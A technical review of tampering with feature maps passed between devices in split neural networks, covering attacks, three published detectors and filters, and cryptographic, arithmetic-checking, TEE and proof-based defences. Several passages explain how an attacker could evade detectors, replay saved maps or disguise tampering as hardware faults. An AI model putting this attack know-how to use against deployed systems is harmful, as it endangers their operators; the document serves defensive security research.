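A copy of the head greatly helped an attacker who changed pixels and would accept any wrong answer, but when the split was early it did little to help the attacker make the network give a particular wrong answer. Feature maps paired with known pictures greatly improved substitute networks. Maps without pictures helped less, although that result comes from a different task. In the vehicle tests, gradients through the victim's tail made the largest difference.

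Intercepted maps can also partly replace queries. In a test of GFCS on ResNet56 with at most 25 queries and no limit on the size of the pixel change, using feature maps raised the success rate from 86 to 98 percent. It also cut the average number of queries in successful attacks from 17.5 to 6.5. No test removed only the queries, so how much they contribute is unknown.

These gains are not comparable across papers. A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector's AP depends on many objects and on how precisely the detector locates them. Limits on pixels and on feature values have different units, and a vehicle has its own evidence, which the tail of a split classifier lacks. Even with the same attacker, results may vary with the split point, since *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* concludes that robustness depends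 jointly on feature map size and on how well the whole network generalises.

A fair comparison would use one network and one split point. It would give the attacker saved feature maps, then add the images that produced them, then the head, and finally the tail. It would also test random noise and replay at every stage. Replay matters most for a split classifier, because an attacker who can send any feature map may gain very little from knowing more.

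## Can a receiver recognise or repair altered feature maps?

A receiver can repair some crude damage to a feature map and recognise many clumsy forgeries, but it cannot tell from the map alone that a genuine map belongs to a different image. Researchers have published three main defences for split networks, and each does well in its own tests. However, the attackers in those tests apparently did not adapt their attacks to the defence, and none of them sent a saved genuine map.

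### A filter after the untrusted device

StAIn's defence against its own attacks is a small network of four convolutional layers. It runs on a trusted device, just before the next trusted layers, and processes each feature map that arrives from an untrusted device. The researchers trained it on altered maps to undo the damage.

Many defences against pixel attacks clean the image before the network processes it. They can't help here because the attacker alters the feature map after the head has correctly computed it from a clean image. For the same reason, StAIn's filter protects only against devices that come before it. If another untrusted device follows, the chain needs another filter.

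The attacks lowered accuracy by 62 points on average. The filter brought it back up to an average of 75.1 percent and increased latency by 4 to 6 percent. VGG16's clean accuracy was 91.71 percent. If the three smaller networks started near 99 percent, as in the 2021 study, average accuracy was roughly 97 percent before the attacks and 35 percent during them, so the filter regained about 40 of the 62 points. VGG16's figures appear to be top-5 accuracies. If they are, the filter restored the correct first guess less often than those figures suggest.

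Some of StAIn's attacks should be easy to undo. The printed version of the modified FGSM usually subtracts the same ε from every number, and a filter can reverse this by adding a constant. After a ReLU, the receiver could calculate ε, because all the values that should be zero would equal −ε. Random noise is harder to remove, but neighbouring values in a feature map tend to be similar, so averaging them helps. A filter may also be able to estimate an erased maximum from the large values around it. But an attacker who knew that the filter added 0.05 to every number could add 0.05 as well, and the filter would then double the error.

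StAIn does not appear to test the filter against an attacker who knows about it. If the filter was also trained and tested on the same attacks, the recovered accuracy is probably too optimistic. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence can overfit to the attack used to train it.

Trained filters for images have a poor record. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes a network that removes adversarial changes from a picture. Because a tiny error left in the pixels grows as it passes through the classifier, the paper trained the denoiser to reduce the difference in the classifier's final outputs rather than in the pixels. It reported much higher accuracy under both white-box and black-box attacks. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*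 (2018) found that the denoiser was not robust. An attacker who knows both networks can compute gradients through them as if they were one. This would be harder in a split system, where the attacker usually lacks access to the tail.

### Telling tampering from radio noise

Yousefi and Debroy try to reject altered maps rather than repair them. Their detector runs at the server before the tail. It has to tolerate impulsive noise, which they had found mostly harmless to VGG19, because a detector triggered by every burst of interference would be useless.

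The server first collects feature maps during a period that Yousefi and Debroy assume is free of attacks. It uses them to train an adversarial VAE (adVAE), a VAE with an extra part that disturbs the codes during training so that the network learns to separate normal codes from abnormal ones. For each new map h, the adVAE produces a code z of 128 numbers and a reconstructed map ĥ. The detector then calculates four quantities.

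The reconstruction error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the map h and its copy ĥ. It should be small for maps like those in the training set. The latent shift is ‖z − z_t‖, where z_t appears to be the code after the extra part has disturbed it. Yousefi and Debroy intend it to measure how far the code departs from normal behaviour.

The other two quantities come from the residuals, the absolute differences between each number in the map and its copy:

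R_i = |h_i − ĥ_i|

The detector takes their median and their median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |R_i − median(R)|

Suppose a map has five numbers, with residuals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The reconstruction error is 0.19, the median is 0.2 and the MAD is 0.1. If a noise spike changes the last residual to 70, the reconstruction error rises to about 4,900, but the median and the MAD stay the same. A forged map that differs slightly from its copy everywhere would change the median while adding little to the total error. The four quantities together can separate a few large errors, which suggest noise, from many small ones, which suggest tampering.

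A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the four quantities for clean maps and flags any map that falls outside it. The SVM needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage over StAIn's filter.

Yousefi and Debroy first tried a simpler detector that used only the reconstruction error and the latent shift, and flagged maps beyond a fixed radius. Without noise, it caught 94.5 percent of altered maps and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of clean ones. With noise, the false-alarm rate rose to 30.1 percent. They also tried a one-class SVM on the same two quantities, but the reported results are inconsistent, because a precision of 1.00 means there were no false alarms, while the false-positive rate is given as 0.88.

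### What the detector catches

The main results for the full detector are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered map as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives AUROC at an interpolation strength of 0.8, along with the accuracy each network lost in 2025 when the attacker's VAE only copied the maps.

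| Split point | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise | Accuracy lost to copying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 | 65.0 |
| AlexNet, layer 6 | 0.733 | 0.768 | 0.528 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.625 | 42.0 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 | 37.0 |
| VGG19, layer 12 | – | 1.000 | – | 63.2 |
| VGG19, layer 16 | – | 1.000 | – | 32.1 |
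| VGG19, layer 18 | – | 0.994 | – | 15.2 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 | 4.2 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 | 67.4 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.943 | 65.4 |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.914 | 53.9 |

Under extreme noise, the detector did little better than guessing at AlexNet's layers 6 and 10 and at VGG19's layer 20. At VGG19's layer 20, AUROC ranged from 0.465 to 0.689 across the five attack strengths. The detector performed much better at MobileNet's two deeper layers.

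Yousefi and Debroy conclude that attacks at deeper layers are stealthier because the altered maps look more like normal ones. In VGG19, however, detection under severe noise drops abruptly, from almost perfect at layers 12, 16 and 18 to close to chance at layer 20, although the maps at layers 16, 18 and 20 are all the same size. Layer 20 is also the only split point where the attacker's VAE made good copies. This suggests that the detector mainly recognises bad copies, although the pattern is rougher in AlexNet and absent in MobileNet.

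The results for different attack strengths suggest the same thing. At VGG19's layer 20 under moderate noise, AUROC was 0.824 when the attacker moved the code a fifth of the way to the target and 0.857 when they moved it all the way. If the detector were responding to the substitution, a fivefold increase in strength should make a larger difference. It may instead be responding to the attacker's decoder, which the map passes through at every strength. Running the detector on copies with an interpolation strength of zero would settle the question, but the published results start at 0.2.

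Without the two noise-resistant quantities, the detector's AUROC at the same layer was 0.348 for the weakest attack under moderate noise. This is worse than guessing, because the detector tended to score clean maps as more suspicious than altered ones. A decoder smooths away irregular detail, so a second VAE may reconstruct its output more accurately than a genuine map. Yousefi and Debroy assume the opposite about reconstruction error.

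Some of the figures need checking. AUROC at AlexNet's layer 8 rises from 0.808 to 0.918 when the noise gets worse, which suggests that differences of about 0.1 can arise from one training run to the next. The test set is also unclear. Yousefi and Debroy describe 2,800 clean maps and 1,200 altered ones, so 30 percent were altered. But they also report accuracy and the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of altered maps caught):

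F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector had an accuracy of 0.852 and an F1 of 0.877 at VGG19's layer 20 with moderate noise and a strength of 0.8. Together these imply that it caught altered maps amounting to about 53 percent of the test set, which is impossible if only 30 percent of the maps were altered.

The mix of clean and altered maps matters because real attacks are likely to be rare. For full-strength attacks under moderate noise, the reported figures imply that the detector caught nearly all the altered maps but also flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. If one map in a thousand is altered, only about one alarm in 250 would be real. Yousefi and Debroy want the server to block flagged maps, so about a quarter of the clean images would get no answer. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the service could add interference to the link so that the detector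 flags clean maps and the server blocks them.

On a server with a dedicated graphics processor, detection took from 6.5 milliseconds per map for the smallest maps from AlexNet to 47 milliseconds for maps of about 400,000 numbers. At 47 milliseconds, a server that handles one map at a time can check about 21 per second, which is enough for a slow camera but not for several video streams. Each split point also needs its own adVAE, so a system that moves the split point must train and store several.

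In these tests the attacker cannot access or query the detector, but the detector is well matched to the attack. Yousefi and Debroy chose a VAE for it because the attacker uses one. An attacker who knew this could train a similar detector on the maps intercepted from the link, which are the same kind of data the server uses. They could then prepare several forged maps and send the one that their own detector scored as least suspicious.

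### Clean, faulty or attacked?

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the cause, because a failing chip needs repair, while an attack may mean rejecting the camera's images. In 2025, Esposito and colleagues began with a classifier that assumed every map was corrupted and only decided whether a hardware fault or an attack was responsible. Its accuracy ranged from 75.9 to 93.9 percent, depending on how strongly the network compressed its feature maps. They built all the examples from only 50 images, which they suggested may have limited how well the classifier generalised.

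In 2026, Esposito and colleagues used 2,500 images and added a third class for clean maps. They split a ResNet-50 at a narrow layer that compresses each map to between 1 and 12 channels. They flipped bits in blocks of values to imitate a faulty graphics processor. For the attacked maps, they used the pixel search described earlier, which edits an image to increase the norm of its feature map until the tail's prediction changes. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on 6,000 maps to distinguish the three classes, and tested it on 750.

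| Channels | Clean maps recognised | Faulty maps recognised | Attacked maps recognised | F1-score | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3% | 96.3% | 86.9% | 90.04% | 26.59% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 96.66% | 26.74% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 97.84% | 31.07% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 99.6% | 93.5% | 96.09% | 33.33% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 95.9% | 98.51% | 34.32% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 98.65% | 34.52% |

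Esposito and colleagues recommend using three channels, which gives an F1-score of 97.84 percent and increases computation by 31.07 percent. The server can run the classifier in parallel with the tail, so the delay may grow by less than this. With only 750 test maps, the differences between the better configurations are too small to be informative. The detailed results for three channels imply an average F1 of about 96.8 percent rather than 97.84. The 86.9 percent in the last row is probably a misprint, since the percentages for attacked maps in that row add up to 91 instead of 100.

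The faulty maps should have been easy to recognise. In five of the six configurations, their values had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.23, compared with about 0.7 for clean maps. Telling attacked maps from clean ones was harder because their standard deviations were much closer (0.74 and 0.70 at three channels). Still, the attacked maps had the larger standard deviation in all six configurations. An attack that increases the norm should have this effect, so the classifier may have learned to recognise this particular attack rather than attacks in general.

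Two methods from earlier research did worse on the same maps. One, designed to find faults, added less than 0.25 percent to the computation, but its F1-score was exactly 66.67 percent in three configurations. A detector that flags every map gets that score when half the maps are faulty, so this method may not have been working at all. The other, designed to find adversarial images, had F1-scores between 64 and 90 percent but added about 180 percent to the computation.

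The results provide little evidence about an attacker on the link. In the tests, the head computed every attacked map from an edited picture, and the 2026 threat model assumes that the communication channel is intact. An attacker who writes values directly into the map can produce patterns that the classifier never saw in training but must still assign to one of its three classes. Such an attacker could also imitate a fault. FeSHI's payload, for example, erases values on purpose, but the damage might well look like a broken chip, and the operator would replace the hardware without looking for an attacker.

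The attacker in these tests did not try to avoid the classifier either. Esposito and colleagues say some attacks were missed because the algorithm makes its maps as similar as possible to normal ones, but the algorithm has no such goal. An attacker who knew of the classifier could look for pixel changes that flip the answer while keeping the norm constant, and nobody has measured how many of those the classifier would catch.

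### Why the attacker should know about the defence

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about a defence except a small secret, such as an encryption key. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. The weights of a trained detector are a poor secret by this standard, particularly if an attacker can train a similar detector from intercepted data. Carlini and colleagues describe stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence as an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no reason to expect the defence to withstand later attacks.

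A proper test of a defence therefore needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is fully specified. The attacker may use everything they know about the defence and is limited only by the stated threat model.

*MagNet* (2017) shows the difference this can make. It protects image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, trained only on normal pictures. It rejects a picture if the reconstruction error is too large, and otherwise passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. Yousefi and Debroy's detector applies much the same idea to feature maps. MagNet did well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported that MagNet did not withstand attacks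 designed with the defence in mind. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reported that MagNet was less effective even against attackers unaware of it when they limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes instead of their Euclidean length.

A defence can survive a weak adaptive attack and still fail against a better one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the original papers had already included some kind of adaptive attack, but the new attacks got past all thirteen defences and were usually simpler than those the original researchers had tried.

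One of their methods is especially relevant to split networks. The attacker edits a picture until its features match those of a normal picture from another class, as Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues did. Any check the defence applies to those features should then give nearly the same result for both pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues used this against a detector that added random noise to each picture and measured how much the class scores changed. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks at a pixel limit of 8/255. When the attack matched the class scores of a normal picture from another class, the detector caught 17 percent with one source of noise and 10 percent with ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also adjusted the altered pictures to withstand the noise, it caught none, which was below its false-alarm rate on normal pictures.

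Another of the thirteen defences is even closer to the split setting. It passed features from an inner layer of a VGG network to a VAE-based classifier and rejected pictures whose class probabilities looked unusual. An ordinary gradient attack on the most important part of the classifier reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 5 percent, and the detector caught only 10 percent of the altered pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the VGG features to those of a clean picture from another class, they fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

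Those attackers had to find small pixel changes that produced the right features. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult when the network has been trained to resist pixel attacks. An attacker using replay doesn't have to search for such changes.

Later work has focused on testing the attacks used in evaluations. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes changing a network slightly so that every input must have an adversarial example, then checking whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, the attack's failure against the original defence is no evidence of robustness. With feature maps, this change is unnecessary because the genuine map of another image is already known to fool the tail and look normal. If a detector that examines only the map catches every attack in a test, those attacks were too weak.

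### A genuine map from the wrong image

When an attacker replays saved maps at random and the camera's surroundings have not changed, the replayed maps have the same statistical distribution as the current ones. For any detector that looks only at the map,

P(alarm | saved map) = P(alarm | current map)

The detector's success rate against replay therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. More training data or a larger network cannot change this. A detector that flags a quarter of clean maps would also flag a quarter of replayed ones, and stricter settings would raise both rates equally.

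In the toy network, if the tail receives four 0s in the first channel and four 3s in the second, the picture may have been bright on the left, or somebody may have replayed an old map. The eight numbers are identical in both cases. A filter can't repair a replayed map, because the map contains no information about the current picture.

Replacing a whole feature map can be safer for an attacker than replacing part of it, although in a pixel attack a smaller change is usually harder to notice. If the attacker replaces half the values at random, values from two different scenes end up next to each other, and a receiver may notice that they don't fit together. Sending the whole saved map avoids both this mismatch and the traces that a VAE leaves.

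The equation stops holding when the receiver has other information. For example, a map saved at noon may look wrong at midnight. Successive frames from a fixed camera usually resemble each other, so a jump from a truck to a fish would be suspicious. None of the three defences uses the order of the maps, and their tests used collections of separate photographs, which have no meaningful order.

Checking the sequence helps least against replayed maps, which would probably benefit an attacker most. The intruder in the empty corridor, for example, would replay the maps the server has been receiving all night, so the sequence would contain no jump. The genuine map, which shows a person suddenly appearing, would look more suspicious. A second camera could reveal the replay, much as honest vehicles limit the damage from a dishonest one, but only if the attacker does not also control its link. Otherwise,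 the receiver needs cryptographic proof that the map came from the right device at the right time, which a better detector cannot provide.

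## Can tampering be prevented or checked for?

Two devices that share a secret key can detect altered or replayed feature maps on the link between them by adding a few bytes to each map. A malicious device is harder to guard against because it has the key and can authenticate a false map. Guarding against this requires checking the device's arithmetic, repeating the computation, running it in protected hardware, or obtaining a mathematical proof of the result.

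### Authenticating the link

For each feature map h, the sender computes a short tag

t = MAC(key, n, h)

where n is a sequence number that goes up by one with every map. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The sender transmits n, h and t. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the map if the two tags differ.

An attacker who changes even one bit of h needs a new tag, and a guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. A replayed map has a genuine tag but keeps its old number, so a receiver that has already accepted map 5,000 rejects map 312. The attacker can't renumber the map because the tag also covers the number.

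Sequence numbers don't reveal delay, because an attacker who holds back every map for a minute still delivers them in order with valid tags. This gives an intruder an extra minute before detection. To make the delay detectable, the sender can include the time in the authenticated data, or the receiver can send a fresh random number for the sender to include. An attacker can still jam the link, but then the operator gets no result rather than a false one.

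Most systems would encrypt the map in the same step, which also stops an eavesdropper from collecting maps to train a VAE. *Ascon-Based Lightweight Cryptography Standards for Constrained Devices* (Sönmez Turan, McKay and colleagues, 2024), a draft US standard, describes a cipher that both encrypts and authenticates data. It requires a number that never repeats under the same key, and the sequence number can be used for this. The cipher can also authenticate data, such as the device's identity, without encrypting it. If the tag is wrong, decryption returns only "fail".

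A 16-byte tag adds about 0.004 percent to a 14 × 14 × 512 map of 32-bit numbers, which takes up 401,408 bytes. It adds 0.3 percent to the 5,488-byte map that Jenhani and colleagues sent between their boards.

If a single tag covers the whole map and an unreliable link drops one packet, the receiver can't verify the rest, even though Itahara and colleagues found that a classifier can tolerate heavy losses. A tag on each packet solves this, because the receiver can discard any packet that fails the check and treat it as lost. With four packets, the tags add 64 bytes, or 1.2 percent, to the smaller map.

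The same method can protect feature maps in external memory if the accelerator keeps the key and the latest sequence numbers on the chip.

### Can small devices afford it?

Yousefi and colleagues assume that encryption takes too much energy and time on small devices. They did not set out to measure how much it takes, and the available figures are mostly evidence against this assumption.

The device in their system already does far more computation than encrypting the feature map would require. At VGG19's layer 20, each of the 100,352 output numbers takes 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 multiplications. The whole layer takes 462 million, or about 1,150 per byte of the map.

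*SensorGuard-RV* (2026) compares circuits for Ascon-128a, a close relative of the cipher in the standard, on a 100 MHz processor. The chosen circuit uses 1,677 lookup tables, performs two rounds of the cipher per clock cycle, and processes a four-byte message in 15 cycles. In the draft standard, each 16-byte block of a long message takes eight rounds, so a circuit of this speed would need four cycles per block. Processing the large map's 25,088 blocks would take about 100,000 cycles, or one millisecond.

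Encrypting and authenticating a feature map also seems to take little energy. *CryptoSRAM* (2025) reports that a dedicated circuit for AES, the most common cipher, processes 0.87 gigabytes per joule, or about 0.46 millijoules for the large map. A radio that draws half a watt and sends 50 megabits per second would use 32 millijoules to transmit the same map, about 70 times as much. The AES mode in that test encrypts without authenticating, so doing both might take about twice the energy of encryption alone.

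Chips without such circuits have to run the cipher in software. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) describes how ESPHome, firmware for home devices, does this on several generations of microcontrollers. ESPHome uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a cipher that suits processors without AES hardware and rejects altered messages before the application receives them. But a light switch sends much less data than a camera. If software took 100 cycles per byte, a 100 MHz processor would need 0.4 seconds for the large map and 5 milliseconds for the smaller one. The objection of Yousefi and colleagues therefore applies to some extent to a slow chip that sends large maps under a tight deadline, but hardly applies to the microcontrollers of Lu and colleagues, which took 43 seconds per image.

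The US standards institute, NIST, published the final Ascon standard in August 2025. It recommends Ascon "wherever resource constraints have hindered the adoption of cryptography" (NIST, 2025), which implies that many small devices still don't use cryptography. Managing the keys may be a bigger obstacle than running the cipher. Each device needs its own key and a safe place to store it. Someone who opens a camera and extracts the key can forge that camera's feature maps.

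### Checking the arithmetic

If a device is dishonest, its neighbours can still check its work with much less computation than repeating it would take. Convolutions and dense layers can be written as matrix multiplications, and in 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a quick test for whether a claimed product is right. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices this takes 3n² multiplications, while computing AB the ordinary way takes n³. At n = 512, the test needs about 170 times fewer multiplications.

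For example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, take

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (2 0; 1 3)

The correct product is (4 6; 10 12), but a dishonest device reports C = (4 6; 10 13). If the checker picks r = (1, 1), then

Br = (2, 4), A(Br) = (10, 22), Cr = (10, 23)

and the mismatch exposes the error. If the checker picks r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10) and the error gets through, because the zero hides the second column. When each entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, two of the four possible vectors catch this error and two miss it.

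In general, if the checker draws each entry of r from a set of |S| values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. If the product is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. Once every entry of r except the one that multiplies it is fixed, only one value of the remaining entry can make the row's total zero, and the checker picks that value with probability at most 1/|S|. After k independent tests, the bound is 1/|S|ᵏ, and a correct product always passes.

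The device must not know r before it reports C. If it knew that r was (1, 1), it could report (4 6; 11 11), which is wrong in two places but gives the same Cr as the correct product.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applies the test to neural networks. It pairs an untrusted graphics processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from all other programs, including the operating system. The graphics processor computes each linear layer, and the TEE checks the result and computes the ReLUs and pooling. These nonlinear steps make up about 1.5 percent of the computation in VGG16.

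For a convolution, the checker can use r to merge all the filters into one. With 512 filters, r has 512 entries, and the merged filter is the sum of the original filters, each multiplied by its entry in r. The checker runs this filter over the layer's input and compares the result with the same weighted sum of the output channels. At VGG19's layer 20, this would take about one million multiplications instead of 462 million, or about 200,000 if the checker prepares a second secret vector in advance.

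The test requires exact arithmetic, because rounding differences would make correct results fail. Tramèr and Boneh therefore converted all values to integers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. They drew each random entry from about a million values and ran the test twice per layer. Over 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than one in 22 billion.

Compared with running the whole network in the TEE, Slalom processed up to 20.3 times as many images per second with VGG16, 3.6 to 6.4 times as many with versions of MobileNet, and 6.6 to 14.4 times as many with ResNets. An unprotected graphics processor was at least 50 times as fast as the TEE, so Slalom is still substantially slower than running without protection.

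Slalom can also hide the feature maps from the graphics processor. The TEE adds a secret random array u to the input x, and because the layer f is linear, it can remove the effect afterwards:

f(x + u) − f(u) = f(x)

The speed-up for VGG16 then falls to 10.7. With this masking, the untrusted chip receives numbers that look random, so it has no feature maps to collect, and a Trojan triggered by a rare feature value would fire only by chance.

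The test would be harder to use between separate devices. To check the second device in a chain, the third needs both the map that the first sent and the second's output before its ReLU. The first device would have to send its map twice, and communication is already the slowest part of the system of Lu and colleagues. Slalom transfers more than 50 megabytes per image for VGG16, which would take eight seconds over a 50-megabit link. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for processors in the same machine, so it suits a company that buys an untrusted accelerator to use beside a trusted processor. In that setting, the test should catch any Trojan that corrupts the output of a linear layer.

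### Repeating the computation

The simplest check is to give the same input to two devices and compare their outputs. This doubles the computation but requires no special mathematics. If the outputs differ, one of the devices is wrong, and a third device can show which. The devices can compare 32-byte hashes, which act as digital fingerprints, instead of whole maps and still detect any difference. But hashes match only if the devices round every number in the same way. If the checker allows small differences, an attacker who knows the tail's weights may find a harmful change within that allowance.

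The devices also have to fail independently. SoWaF's Trojan depends only on the input, so two copies of an infected chip would reorder the same channels for the same image, and their outputs would agree. Chips from different suppliers would avoid this unless both suppliers were dishonest.

Checking a random sample costs less. If the checker repeats a share p of the computations, and the device can't tell which, the probability of catching at least one of m altered maps is

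1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 5 percent, the chance of detection is 64 percent for 20 altered maps and 95 percent for 60. An attacker who wants to disrupt a service for days would almost certainly be caught, but one who needs only a single false answer has a 95 percent chance of escaping.

Anyone who checks an answer by repeating the computation needs the weights. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkComposer* that customers of an AI service could verify answers this way if the weights were not trade secrets. When a network is split among one owner's devices, the owner has the weights, so secrecy is less of a problem.

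### Running the layers in protected hardware

A TEE can also run the layers itself and sign a statement of what code it is running, which a remote receiver can verify with the manufacturer's public key. If the TEE also holds the authentication key, malicious software elsewhere on the device cannot forge tags.

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi et al., 2020) tested this on a small board with Arm TrustZone, the most common TEE on edge devices. Protecting one layer added 3 percent overhead, and filling the available secure memory with layers added up to 10 percent. The design protects the last layers because it was meant to stop attackers from learning about the training data. The earlier layers run in the ordinary operating system and pass their feature map to the TEE through shared memory, where malicious software could still tamper with it.

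Closing this gap requires running every layer inside the TEE, starting from the camera. Mo and colleagues note that TrustZone can put a camera under the TEE's control, but edge devices typically have only about 16 megabytes of secure memory. VGG16, at 550 megabytes, is too large to fit. A compact network like MobileNetV2 might fit, but if it fits on one device, there may be no need to split it.

The owner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a TEE can't protect against a Trojan in its own circuits. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that by 2018 researchers had also found several ways to extract secrets from Intel's TEE.

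### Proofs of correct inference

A device can instead prove that it computed each answer correctly. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the network with those weights produces this output from the stated input.

Many of these systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a large sum without adding up its terms. Suppose a device claims that

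h(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. It sends q(z) = h(z, 0) + h(z, 1) = 7z + 1, and the checker confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 9. The checker then picks a random number, say 5, and computes q(5) = 36. The device must now show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 36, which is the same kind of claim with one variable fewer. After the last round, the checker evaluates h at a single random point. A device that falsely claims a total of 10 has to send a different line, such as 8z + 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a random number from a large range almost always exposes the lie. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds.

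Proofs for CNNs have become much faster. Older systems include vCNN and zkCNN (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a proving time about ten times as long as ordinary inference on a processor. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) tests the tool EZKL on a small deepfake detector, and *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a full-size ResNet-50.

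| System | Network | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| vCNN | VGG16 | 8 hours | 19.4 s |
| zkCNN | VGG16 | 88.3 s | 0.06 s |
| VerfCNN | VGG16 | 12.6 s | – |
| zkPyTorch | VGG16 for CIFAR-10 | 2.2 s | – |
| EZKL | CNN with four blocks | About 15 s | Under 1 s |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50 | 6,270 s | 62.8 s |

The times in the table come from different machines and probably different networks. The survey lists zkCNN's VGG16 with 15 million weights, while the 550-megabyte version in Slalom has about 138 million. A better guide to the time needed for ordinary photographs is ZKTorch, which took an hour and three quarters to produce a proof for ResNet-50 on a server with four terabytes of memory. Checking the proof takes a minute, but a server of that kind can run ResNet-50 in well under a second, so an owner who has the weights and the input would do better to repeat the computation.

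Proofs are also a poor fit for horizontal collaboration because the untrusted device has to produce them. The proving key for the small deepfake detector is 1.32 gigabytes, about 2,600 times the memory of a typical microcontroller.

Sanjaya and colleagues' zkComposer suits split networks better because it divides the proof at layer boundaries and links neighbouring parts through a shared commitment to the feature map between them. If a device altered the map after committing to it, the two parts would no longer match. zkComposer uses this division to produce one server's proof in parallel, up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN, but separate devices could in principle each prove their own layers.

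A proof covers only the input that the prover names. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), zkCNN's guarantee is that a prover should not be able to get a prediction accepted if it differs from the committed model's prediction for that input. A dishonest first device could therefore run the head correctly on yesterday's photograph of an empty corridor. Its arithmetic would pass Freivalds' test, a second device given the same photograph would get the same result, and the proof would be valid. To expose the substitution, the camera's sensor could sign each picture together with the time, using a key that the rest of the device cannot read.
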